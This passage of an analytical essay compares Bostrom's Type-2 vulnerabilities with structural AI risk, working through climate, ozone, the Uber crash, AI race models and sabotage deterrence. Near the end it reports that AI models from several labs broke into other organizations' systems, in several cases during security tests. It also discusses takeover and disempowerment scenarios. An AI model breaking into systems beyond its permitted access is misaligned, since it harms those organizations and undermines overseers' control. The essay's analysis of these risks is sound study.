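The longer trend is somewhat better. According to UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), the forecast for warming under current policies fell from 3.1 to 2.8°C in a year, although a change of method accounted for about 0.1°C of the improvement. Part of the explanation may be that X, the difference in cost between the harmful action and the best alternative, falls as clean energy gets cheaper. Once X falls below zero, even a selfish person prefers the clean option, which is why the "worse global warming" scenario has to make clean energy expensive. In National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030*,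 Mohamed Adow of the think tank Power Shift Africa observes that renewable technology is expanding rapidly while governments are slow to move away from fossil fuels.

The model also treats everyone as equally powerful, but some real emitters matter far more than others. The G20 countries produce about three-quarters of global emissions, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's. UNEP expected the American withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement to add about 0.1°C to the warming forecast under countries' pledges. Five years of global carbon dioxide emissions would add as much. Individuals thus face a Type-2b problem with billions of participants, while governments face one in which a few participants matter a great deal. Still, no single country could cause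 or prevent most of the warming.

### Why the ozone layer was easier to protect

Bostrom names ozone depletion as a global collective action problem that countries solved. Manufacturers had used CFCs in refrigerators and aerosol sprays since the 1930s. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) explains that these chemicals drift for decades until they reach the upper stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Each chlorine atom then destroys ozone repeatedly. A single refrigerator owner could not noticeably damage the ozone layer, but all of them together could.

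Countries agreed to phase out these chemicals under the 1987 Montreal Protocol. According to the World Meteorological Organization, the treaty has led to the phase-out of over 99 per cent of the production and consumption of the ozone-depleting substances it controls, and the ozone layer is on track to return to 1980s levels by mid-century.

The size of the ozone hole in a single year can mislead in either direction about the long-term trend. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years because of an unusually strong polar vortex. Paul Newman, a scientist quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), estimates that the 2026 hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still as common as at their peak in 2000. That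 would have made it roughly 10 to 20 per cent larger.

Ozone depletion was an easier problem than climate change for several reasons. CFCs had fairly few uses, such as cooling, foams and sprays, while almost every part of the economy emits greenhouse gases. Giving up CFCs was therefore easier for people, provided they had substitutes. Governments could also control the factories that made the chemicals, without having to supervise everyone with a refrigerator. The evidence of harm was also striking. British scientists reported in 1985 that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning, and satellites then showed that the thinning covered the whole continent.

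The treaty also gave poorer countries more to gain by joining. According to WMO's *Expanding the Watch*, a Multilateral Fund helps developing countries meet their obligations. Payments like this can work because they can leave both sides better off. In the illustration, each person who abstains gives up $100 and spares the world $300 of damage, so everyone else could pay them more than $100 and still benefit. Payments can work for climate change too, but they would have to be much larger.

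Countries are still phasing out one family of chemicals and reducing another, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) stresses that further progress depends on money, accessible alternatives and reliable monitoring. The ozone case shows that countries can solve a Type-2b problem without a world government when stopping costs little, but it gives less reason for optimism about a technology that people would find very expensive to give up.

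### Where Type-2b meets Type-2a

The line between Type-2a and Type-2b is not always clear, because governments and large companies can be too powerful to count as insignificant but too weak to devastate civilization alone. The line is even harder to draw when the harm depends on chance.

Suppose five actors each take a gamble with an independent 2 per cent chance of devastating civilization. The chance that none of the gambles does so is 0.98 to the power of five, or about 90 per cent, so the chance of devastation is about 10 per cent. With fifty such actors, it rises to about 64 per cent. The table compares these cases with two others, and counts devastation as the death of 15 per cent of eight billion people.

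| Number of actors | Chance of disaster from each | Total chance | Expected deaths from each actor's gamble | Fall in total chance if one abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | about 10% | 24 million | 1.8 points |
| 50 | 2% | about 64% | 24 million | 0.7 points |
| 5 | 18% | about 63% | 216 million | 8.1 points |
| 1 million | 1 in a million | about 63% | 1,200 | 0.00004 points |

Fifty actors each running a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe produce about the same total danger as five at 18 per cent or a million at one in a million. Each actor's power is therefore a better guide than the total for distinguishing Type-2a from Type-2b. A gamble with an expected death toll of 24 million is not a "slightly damaging action", whether five actors take it or fifty, so adding 45 actors makes a Type-2a vulnerability worse without turning it into Type-2b. With a million actors, each gamble is still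 terrible by ordinary standards, but no single actor's restraint noticeably reduces the total.

Bostrom also mostly distinguishes Type-2a from Type-2b by power, since a single Type-2a actor can usually devastate civilization. But he counts as a special case of Type-2a a group of regimes that jointly reach the threshold by killing large parts of their own populations, though perhaps none could reach it alone. Like the nuclear states, each of these regimes does enormous harm. The most consistent reading is that the type depends on the size of each actor's contribution. Small contributions add up to devastation only if many actors make them, but the involvement of many actors doesn't mean that each contribution is small.

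Power also affects how strong a motive someone needs. An actor that runs a 2 per cent risk of devastating civilization usually runs much the same risk of ruining itself, so it needs a strong motive, such as a great prize or fear of a rival. A driver bears almost none of the damage from driving and needs only the prospect of a quicker journey. Better information can therefore change a Type-2a actor's mind directly. If the actor learned that the risk was 20 per cent, it might decide that the prize was not worth it. A driver who learned that the climate was ten times more sensitive might vote differently, but would have practically the same selfish reason to drive.

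The number of actors still matters. One cautious actor among five reduces the total danger by 1.8 percentage points, while one among fifty reduces it by only 0.7 points because the others would probably cause a disaster anyway. Agreement is also harder to reach among fifty. These figures assume that the risks are independent. If all fifty relied on the same mistaken calculation, they would succeed or fail together, and the total danger could be as low as 2 per cent.

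A handful of firms could be involved in either a Type-2a or a Type-2b vulnerability. Bostrom expects Type-2a actors to be mainly states, perhaps with a few especially powerful non-state actors. Five AI developers that each ran a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe would qualify, even without armies. If five firms sold a fuel or a refrigerant, the harm would come from billions of small uses, each of which slightly benefited the user. That would be a Type-2b problem, which a regulator might tackle through the sellers. One company could be involved in both types if it took a dangerous gamble to develop a product whose everyday use also did a little damage. Its rivals' restraint might persuade it to give up the gamble, but would do little to change its customers' reasons for using the product.

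## How structural AI risk works and how it overlaps with Type-2

Bostrom imagined technologies that could ruin civilization and asked who would have reason to use them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe came to incentives from the opposite direction, by examining how people explain harms from AI. They thought most explanations did not trace the causes back far enough.

### Beyond the last step

Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the chain of causes leading to an accident or misuse is often long enough to offer many chances to intervene early. They don't dismiss the usual remedies, such as better engineering and punishment, which act later in the chain.

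Their historical example is the European railway system in 1914. Armies needed trains to reach the front, and the timetables interlocked, so governments had to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped cause the First World War and make it so large. A government that delayed risked meeting an enemy already in position, while one that mobilized to defend itself could look as if it was about to attack. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still debate how much the railways mattered, so the example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't prove that it caused this war.

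One way to test for structural causes is to ask whether changing a single agent would remove most of the danger, for example by denying a criminal access to the technology or making an engineer more patient and competent. People who explain a risk as misuse or accident tend to assume it would. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations the risk would be basically unchanged. They compare these situations to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide.

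Suppose 200 skiers cross an unstable slope in one day, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of starting an avalanche. The chance of an avalanche is about 98 per cent, and it falls by only about 0.04 percentage points if one skier stays home. If a patrol made the slope safe enough to cut each skier's chance to 0.1 per cent, the overall chance would fall to about 18 per cent without any change in how people skied.

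Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking these questions about any new technology. Does it make defensive actions harder to distinguish from offensive ones? Does it produce capabilities that could spread easily and be used for both harmful and useful purposes? Does it increase uncertainty or misunderstanding? Does it create new trade-offs between private gain and public harm, or between safety and performance? Does it make competition seem more winner-take-all? Some of these questions are about what people gain from a harmful action, and others are about what they can know. A technology could lead to a war between two governments with nothing to gain from it, if it caused each to misread the other.

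### How AI changes people's situation

In one form of structural risk, AI changes political, economic or social conditions in ways that push even competent and well-intentioned people towards harmful or risky choices. The most fully developed example is the threat to secure second-strike forces, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe give several others.

Many analysts worry that AI will help attackers in cyberspace more than defenders, which would worsen the cybersecurity dilemma. A state that wants to protect its networks has reason to break into a rival's networks first, to learn what the rival is planning. If the rival finds the intruder, it can't easily tell whether the intruder is there to watch for an attack or to prepare one. Waiting to find out becomes more dangerous as the attacker's advantage grows.

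AI could also concentrate markets by increasing returns to scale. Suppose an AI model costs $1 billion to develop and $10 a year to run for each customer. To cover its costs in the first year, a company with 10 million customers must charge each of them $110, while a company with 100 million needs to charge only $20. The larger company can undercut the smaller one without doing anything dishonest, and may end up with the whole market. Similarly, if AI makes machines a cheaper substitute for workers, each employer has a reason to replace staff, whatever the effect on overall wages. And if personal data become easier to collect and sell, companies have more reason to gather them.

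Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered these as possibilities, and the evidence for them is still uneven. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of the software tools that let AI models act on other systems, describes the structural risks of AI agents as mostly theoretical so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that the deployment of general-purpose AI is already affecting labour markets and cybersecurity. These claims are compatible because the report covers all general-purpose AI, and an effect on a labour market may not be a large harm. Together, they suggest that the mechanisms are better established than the size of the damage.

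### How people's situation changes AI

Existing pressures also act in the other direction, affecting how people build and use AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is a crash on 18 March 2018, in which Uber's self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that the car had detected Herzberg early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, and that engineers had deliberately switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit. On this account, better engineers might have helped, but company politics and market competition had made a dangerous choice attractive.

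Fortune (2018) reported the federal investigation's preliminary finding that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg about six seconds before impact. The software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and did not determine that hard braking was needed until 1.3 seconds before impact. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) reported that investigators later found the system had never recognized her as a jaywalking pedestrian and was not designed to avoid an imminent collision. The early commentators therefore had a point about the software, though the disabled brake also mattered.

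The car also had a human driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigated the crash, voted unanimously that the probable cause was her failure to do so because she was distracted. But Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) reports that the board's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organization that had not made safety its top priority. The board also criticized Uber's "ineffective safety culture".

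The crash is hard to classify with the one-agent test. An attentive driver would probably have saved Herzberg's life, but replacing one driver would have done little to reduce the danger from a whole fleet of cars with the same software and the same brakes switched off. Uber's management could have removed much of that danger on its own, so the risk looks structural if the "agent" is an employee and much less so if it is the company. It is also unclear how much competition was to blame, since a company with no rivals could still have had careless managers.

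Within a country, governments can change such pressures through regulation and legal liability that apply to every company, though Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that regulators often lack money and expertise. No central authority can do the same between countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from the machines' speed. He knew the weapons could fail dangerously but still thought competition might make them necessary.

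More recently, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, found competitive dynamics among the most severe risks, which supports the claim that such pressures are important. It also concluded that the actors whom experts consider most responsible for reducing AI risks have competitive reasons not to take precautions, while users and the wider public bear much of the harm. Other safety-critical industries deal with this through mandatory standards, enforcement and liability, which are new or missing for AI. The survey reports what experts believe and does not measure how far competition has lowered safety standards.

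### A perspective or a category

If incentives can contribute to accidents and misuse, structural risk may not be a separate kind of risk. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone argue that structure is primarily a perspective that people can apply to any risk. It therefore makes little sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. It is better to ask how much changing the incentives behind a particular risk would reduce it, compared with other measures.

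Clarke and Whittlestone still find it useful to distinguish two groups of risks, one for each direction of influence. One is "AI risks with structural causes", such as a developer's decision to trade safety for performance. The other is "non-AI risks partly caused by AI", such as a nuclear war that starts because AI has made missiles easier to find. Either group can include accidents and misuse, but the result might also be disastrous without any malice or incompetence if companies gradually hand control to AI systems because they can't otherwise compete. Clarke and Whittlestone accept defining a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, as long as whoever defines it admits that its boundaries are vague.

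In *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger recommended their post as a primer. He also claimed that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, which is the kind of statement about proportions they had advised against. His claim makes more sense if it means that incentives matter a great deal in most likely routes to catastrophe.

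Krueger argues that the terms "accident" and "misuse" are both misleading, because the first suggests that nobody could have foreseen the disaster and the second suggests that someone intended it. In his view, almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of catastrophe in return for a large personal benefit. This is very close to Bostrom's idea of a risk externality. Krueger prefers the finer distinctions of the law, where someone who knowingly takes an unjustified risk can be reckless without intending harm. In a comment on Clarke and Whittlestone's post, he objected to their description of the Uber crash as partly an accident, because he found it hard to imagine that the engineers didn't realize they were making the car less safe.

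Many of the replies to Krueger were about the word "accident". Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that the official commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote Google DeepMind's safety plan, thought "structural" was more likely than "accident" to excuse people. He said people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, whereas a problem "in the structure" sounds as if no person or organization did anything wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that people who hear "accident" will ask developers to be more careful and overlook the incentives that push against caution.

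Byrnes also defended the distinction on more substantive grounds. An AI system might kill everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on, or because they wanted it to. Experts need a way to separate the two cases because newcomers often assume that anyone who warns about AI means the second. But he agreed that accident and misuse don't cover everything. Two countries might each order an AI system to win a war, and between them the systems might kill everyone. Each system would have done what its designers wanted, and it would be strange to call either country's conduct misuse.

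By the end, the two sides were closer than the post's title suggests. It is worth knowing whether an AI system did what its designers wanted, but that doesn't explain why they built it or took the risk. Clarke came to think that even talk of structural categories was mostly confusing, because disasters usually result from a mixture of malice, incompetence and incentives. The philosophical paper *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) gives a practical reason to examine incentives anyway. Social measures such as mandatory assessments by outside experts could plausibly reduce the risks of both AI takeover and catastrophic misuse.

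### Why one agent's restraint may not help

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), AI safety researcher Andrew Critch tries to explain why some dangers persist whoever is involved. He describes a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process because it tends to continue despite interference and doesn't depend on who does what. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may even be easier than persuading one person to leave the group.

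Critch's main example is an economy in which companies automate more and more of their work because companies that don't do so fall behind. In one version managers' jobs are automated first, and in another engineers' jobs are. Banks may fail to keep up with the automated companies or may automate themselves. In every version, companies come to trade mainly with each other and eventually use up resources that people need to survive. Critch compares the competitive pressure to a control loop, which corrects departures from a course as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature. He thinks Zwetsloot and Dafoe paid too little attention to these loops.

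One objection is that competition alone doesn't explain the ending. If each company's AI systems faithfully served its human owners, it is hard to see why the company would destroy what those owners needed to live. Critch partly allows for this objection, since he recommends both giving AI systems strong preferences against marginalizing people and reducing the competitive pressure. He considers the two approaches complementary and arguably both necessary.

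Critch's idea also helps to separate two reasons why a risk might survive one agent's restraint. The agent may be too small to matter, or it may be important but replaceable. If one driver gives up their car, emissions barely fall, even if nobody takes the driver's place. In the earlier example, five actors each run a 2 per cent risk of devastating civilization. Each contribution is large, so if one actor stops, the total risk falls from about 10 to about 8 per cent, but it returns to about 10 per cent if a new actor starts running the same risk. A small agent's restraint becomes useful if enough others join in, while a replaceable agent's restraint is useful only if something keeps the replacement out.

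In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, Kyle Kilian (2024) tries to develop the structural perspective into a fuller theory by dividing structural risks into three groups. In the first, an existing social condition contributes to the danger from AI, as when a custom of publishing software openly helps unsafe models spread. In the second, an AI system changes society, as social media algorithms may have done by promoting extreme content. The third consists of harmful feedback loops, as when distrust of China encouraged the United States to restrict exports of advanced chips, which encouraged China to develop its own chip industry faster. Kilian traces all three to changes in trust, power and incentives.

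The feedback loops are a useful addition because they show why it can be pointless to argue whether AI or its environment came first. But Kilian counts so many risks as structural, including the use of AI to design a biological weapon, that the label no longer separates one group of risks from another. He grants that structural risks are hard to disentangle and may be clearer when treated as a perspective. By contrast, Justin, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, restricts the term to harms from an accumulation of events for which nobody in particular is to blame, such as the effects of burning oil. His definition is nearly Type-2b without the requirement of devastation, and it would exclude the Uber engineers' decision.

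On balance, Clarke and Whittlestone's position is the most convincing. A structural perspective applies to almost any risk, while structural risk as a category is useful mainly for harms that involve neither malice nor malfunction.

### Comparing structural risk with Type-2

Type-2 vulnerabilities and structural risks both depend on ordinary motives, but only Type-2b vulnerabilities always pass the one-agent test.

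Suppose two nuclear states in a crisis each have an independent 20 per cent chance of striking first. The chance that at least one strikes is 36 per cent. If one state firmly decided never to strike first, the chance would fall to 20 per cent. If the other state knew about that decision and had been acting only out of fear, the chance could fall almost to zero. One government's behaviour can therefore greatly reduce the risk, even though the pressure on both governments is a standard example of structural risk.

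A better test for both types is to replace the agent with another normal one. A different government with ordinary aims would have the same reason to strike, just as a different commuter would have the same reason to drive. But under Type-1, the threat from a rare person who wants to destroy a city would disappear if an ordinary person took their place. The test also fits the Uber case reasonably well, if other engineers under the same pressure would have made the same choice.

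Structural risk is wider than Type-2, partly because it has no threshold of severity and so can cover a monopoly, a loss of privacy or a single death. It can also arise from confusion as well as from incentives. The two overlap when a government wrongly expects an attack and so sees an incentive to strike first. But other kinds of confusion give nobody a new reason to do harm. For example, Clarke and Whittlestone suggest that AI-generated misinformation could make it harder for people to agree on how to respond to a global crisis. Bostrom treats the world's limited ability to coordinate as a background condition, but in this example the technology makes it worse.

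Structural causes can also lie behind a wider range of accidents than Type-2a covers. Bostrom counts an accident under Type-2a only if coordination would have prevented it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe set no such condition, so they can count pressure from a manager inside one company as a structural cause. The contrast isn't absolute, since Bostrom says in a note that the people who allocate science funding may have different priorities from the public that provides it, which he also treats as a kind of coordination problem.

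Structural risk is narrower than Type-2 in one respect, because Zwetsloot and Dafoe write only about AI, while Bostrom writes about all technology. Their reasoning also applies to other technologies, as the railway example shows. The table applies both definitions to particular cases.

| Case | Structural risk from AI? | Type-2 vulnerability? |
|---|---|---|
| New sensors that don't use AI make a nuclear first strike safe | No | Yes, Type-2a |
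| AI makes a nuclear first strike safe | Yes | Yes, Type-2a |
| Rivalry leads AI developers to take gambles that could devastate civilization | Yes | Yes, Type-2a |
| People burn fossil fuels in a far more sensitive climate | No | Yes, Type-2b |
| Very many small uses of AI, each profitable, add up to devastation | Yes | Yes, Type-2b |
| Uber engineers switch off a brake under competitive pressure | Yes, in part | No, the harm is far too small |
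| AI gives one company a monopoly | Yes | No, unless devastation follows |
| AI-generated misinformation weakens the response to a pandemic | Yes | No, unless incentives to do harm also lead to devastation |
| AI lets a terrorist design a pathogen that kills billions | Yes, if structure includes the spread of dangerous capabilities | No, this is Type-1 |

Every Type-2 vulnerability is structural in the general sense, because each involves a technology that gives normal people an incentive to act destructively. Such a vulnerability is a structural risk from AI only if AI helps create the incentive or the incentive affects how people build or use AI. Structural risks from AI fall outside Type-2 when the harm is too small, when it comes from confusion or weaker coordination without a reward for doing harm, or when the danger is that a destructive ability reaches the few people who want to use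 it.

Some structural risks from AI that are not Type-2 vulnerabilities could still make one worse. If misinformation made an arms-control treaty harder to negotiate, two states would find it harder to remove their existing reasons to strike first, even though the misinformation gave them no new ones.

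## AI development races as a Type-2a risk

Bostrom treats a race to build superintelligent machines as a possible real-world Type-2a vulnerability, like the bomb test in "Castle Bravissimo". In bad circumstances, the leading developer might have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and giving up its lead to someone willing to take greater risks.

This choice would be hard even for a developer that didn't care who won. Suppose the leader's AI has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it launches now, and a 5 per cent chance after another year of safety work. If the leader waits, a more reckless rival may launch first, with a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe. Launching now is safer if the rival is more than about 43 per cent likely to launch first. If the leader also thinks a rival's success would be only half as good as its own, the threshold for launching now falls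 to about 23 per cent. The rival may be making the same calculation about the leader.

A disaster after such a launch would count as Type-2a only if the developers would have waited had everyone else waited too. Zvi Mowshowitz raises a similar question in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, where he wants Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. Amodei opposes a complete pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and partly because he thinks AI has great benefits and that people can build it safely. Only the first reason is a Type-2a reason to continue, since a pause that included those states would remove it.

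### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which Bostrom cites in a note, models how careful teams would be when competing to build AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If µ is large, differences in capability usually matter more than anything a team can gain by taking fewer precautions.

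A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who succeeds if enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if enmity is 1. Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The teams are then in the same position and choose the same s, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Its expected value is s if it wins and s(1 − e) if it loses, so this extra chance is worth εse/µ. But lowering safety also makes the team's own AI slightly more dangerous, which reduces its expected value by ε/n because it faces this extra risk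 only if it wins. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is more than 1, the teams take full precautions.

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75, so the chance of disaster is 25 per cent.

If each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability x chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. In the example this is x/2. The more capable team always wins, and the higher of two random capabilities between 0 and 1.5 is 1 on average. The winner's average safety level is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. A weak team takes few precautions because it would rarely win, and a stronger team has to take this into account. Only a team with the highest possible capability would be as careful as it would be if it knew no team's capability, including its own.

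If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must lower its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be almost s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader can set its safety no higher than Δ/e, or 1 if that is lower. If enmity, e, is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. The average over all possible leads in the example is about 52 per cent.

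The table applies the formulas to this example and three others.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (µ) | Disaster risk if no capabilities are known | If each team knows its own | If all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

The most surprising result is that the race is safest when teams know nothing about where they stand. Such a team has less reason to cut safety, because doing so makes its AI more dangerous in every case where it wins but changes who wins only if the teams are close. A team that knows it is just behind can see that a small cut in safety would win the race, so the leader has to cut its own safety first.

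It is less clear whether teams should keep their capabilities private. If capability matters a lot, secrecy helps, because the winner takes large risks only if every team is weak. Public information creates danger whenever the top two teams are close, even if both are strong. But with less enmity and a smaller µ, as in the table's second row, public information can be slightly safer. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy makes it harder for teams to build the trust they need for an agreement.

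Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent, because at least one of the five is likely to be capable enough to win safely.

In the model, racing can be rational even though a disaster would leave the winner with nothing. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and a rival would launch with a 90 per cent chance of success. Losing is then worth 0.45, so a team would rather win even with a 54 per cent chance of disaster. If teams agreed that the risk was higher than that, they would have a selfish reason to stop. But they may not agree, and the team with the lowest estimate of the danger has the most reason to hurry. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 study that found 72 research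 programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, including several whose developers dismissed safety concerns.

Governments may also believe that being ahead in AI makes them safer. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) links this belief to an older theory of international relations, in which a much stronger state has no need to fight and a weaker one would be foolish to try. But that theory is about attacks by rivals, and being ahead of them wouldn't protect a country from its own malfunctioning AI.

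### Laggards and the size of the prize

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins, so a tiny advantage can decide the race. Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, considers states that face a similar trade-off between safety and performance, but in races where a small lead may matter less. A state that overestimates its rival may put too much effort into capability, while one that learns it is far behind may give up, which reduces the risk. Two states that learn they are close may cut their precautions drastically. On balance, public information is less risky than private information in this model, except when small leads make victory much more likely. The older warning about information therefore applies best to races that are close to winner-take-all.

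In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe add time to the problem. Two states gradually learn more about a dangerous technology and must decide whether to deploy it now or wait until they understand it better. If they are only moderately hostile, or one is far behind, the laggard doesn't risk deploying early, and the danger rises if it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it may deploy early because it can't win any other way, and the danger falls if it catches up. A close race can therefore be safer or more dangerous than an unequal one, depending on how much the laggard fears defeat.

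They also find that safety research can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose a state could deploy a weak version of a technology with a 2 per cent chance of disaster or a powerful version with a 20 per cent chance, and it chooses the weak one. Researchers then reduce the powerful version's risk to 8 per cent. If the state now switches to the powerful version, the chance of disaster rises from 2 to 8 per cent. If the researchers had reduced the powerful version's risk to 1 per cent, the switch would have made everyone safer. The example supports larger improvements in safety, or limits on what states deploy, rather than abandoning safety research.

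In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which they could choose safe or unsafe development. They responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. An evolutionary game model, in which successful strategies spread, reproduced this behaviour using only a few strategies that depended on the rival's behaviour. A laboratory game can't show how a large company would behave, but the results suggest that people in a race take risks for reasons besides a taste for risk.

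All these incentives depend on how much better it is to come first than second. If several companies can profit from similar AI systems, a rival's success does them limited harm, and enmity in the model should be low. Halving enmity in the original two-team example reduces the risk when capabilities are public from 52 to 30 per cent. This is a good objection to treating ordinary commercial competition as winner-takes-all, but it is less convincing if AI can speed up its own development, because a small lead might then grow into a very large one. States may also compete for reasons other than a decisive advantage. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes Barnhart's work on the role of prestige in the US-Soviet space race.

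*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a pact in which the laggard in a technology race gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize is large, the pact works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. One likely reason is that a laggard close behind has too good a chance of winning to give up, while a leader far ahead has little reason to share its discoveries.

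### Attacking a rival's project

A state that expects to lose an AI race could try to sabotage the rival in the lead. This is a separate first-strike problem, because the attack could start a war even if the rival's AI would have been safe.

The best-known proposal on this subject is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang. They argue that states can deter each other from racing for AI dominance by threatening to disable rival projects, through methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

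Suppose a state would lose 100 if its rival built superintelligence first, and that sabotage would halve the chance of this but lead to a loss of 20 from retaliation and other damage. Sabotage is worthwhile once the rival's chance of success is above 40 per cent. If the rival knows this, it may hold back before reaching that point, as Hendrycks and his co-authors hope. But if the rival plans to move its computers somewhere much harder to attack, the first state has a reason to strike before the move, so a threat meant to slow the race could cause an attack earlier than anyone wanted.

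Critics, including Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that is hard to miss, whereas sabotage has to stop a research project before some uncertain point. Developers can spread computing across many sites or keep copies of a model, and satellites can't detect improvements in algorithms. A state might therefore miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. Supporters of the strategy can reply that very large projects are hard to hide from spies, and that even an unreliable threat might discourage a reckless bid. This reply is reasonable where progress depends on enormous data centres, but it doesn't settle when a project becomes dangerous enough to sabotage. Two governments that set different thresholds could each think the other had started the conflict.

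Poor safety could also provoke an attack. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports on games in which participants acted out the development of advanced AI. In most of them, states competed through their companies. According to the paper, weak precautions at one country's leading firm can lead an opposing state to attack physically. The games are evidence that people find this escalation plausible, but not of how likely a real government would be to order it. A race leader worried about attack would have a reason to be more careful, but also to hide what it was doing.

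### Pauses and pledges in 2026

The conduct of AI companies in 2026 partly tests the models. In February, Anthropic weakened its promise to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This resembles the models' equilibrium when capabilities are public, in which the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows.

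KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists disclosures between July and September that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had broken into other organizations' systems, in several cases during security tests. The most prominent victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

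*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, August 2026) compared the situation to a motor race under a caution flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. Siegler noted that the companies had no formal agreement to do this. The phrase "pacing the frontier" was in use by then.

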